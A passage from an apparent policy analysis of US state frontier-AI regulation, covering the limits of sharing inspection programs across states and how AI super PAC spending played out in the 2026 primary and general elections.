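Other states would also find it hard to check California's inspections. A New York official can read a published framework and compare it with New York's law, but an inspector's report on a company's weak points has to stay secret. New York would have to trust California, negotiate access to the report or send its own inspectors. California, New York and Illinois could share one inspection team and charge developers for it, as New York and Illinois already do for oversight, but none of their laws sets up such a team. Disclosure rules spread between states more easily than inspection programs because a legislature can copy the text of another state's rule, while each new inspection program needs money and people.

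### What the 2026 elections changed

Campaign money gave state politicians another reason to be careful. Leading the Future, a super PAC that started in August 2025 with about $100 million, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Its main opponent, Public First, has significant backing from Anthropic and wants stronger safeguards. Groups funded by Meta had $65 million for state candidates, according to *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026).

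The two networks fought hardest over Bores, who ran for Congress in New York. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost the Democratic primary in June. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result was not a vote for lighter rules. Bores's loss may still have discouraged other sponsors, since few state legislators can expect $15 million in help if an industry group campaigns against them.

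The November results weakened that threat. Leading the Future's largest spending on a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost. The group finished the election cycle with just over $20 million. Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Most Republicans backed by either network lost, which suggests that a good year for Democrats mattered more than AI policy. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow 2026) credits anger about data centers with helping Democrats, but a voter who dislikes a data center may have no opinion about how its owner guards model weights. The losses therefore do not show that voters want strict rules for frontier models, but they do let a governor sign a stricter law with less worry about industry money and less reason to expect Congress to override it.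 Trump, however, will still be in office during the 2027 and 2028 legislative sessions, and his staff can keep calling Republican legislators.

Utah may be the first test of whether those calls still work. Fiefia defeated an incumbent state senator whom Leading the Future supported, according to PYMNTS's *States Defy Washington, Tech Lobby as Voter Backlash Fuels AI Regulation*, and he plans to bring back the proposal that the White House called unfixable.
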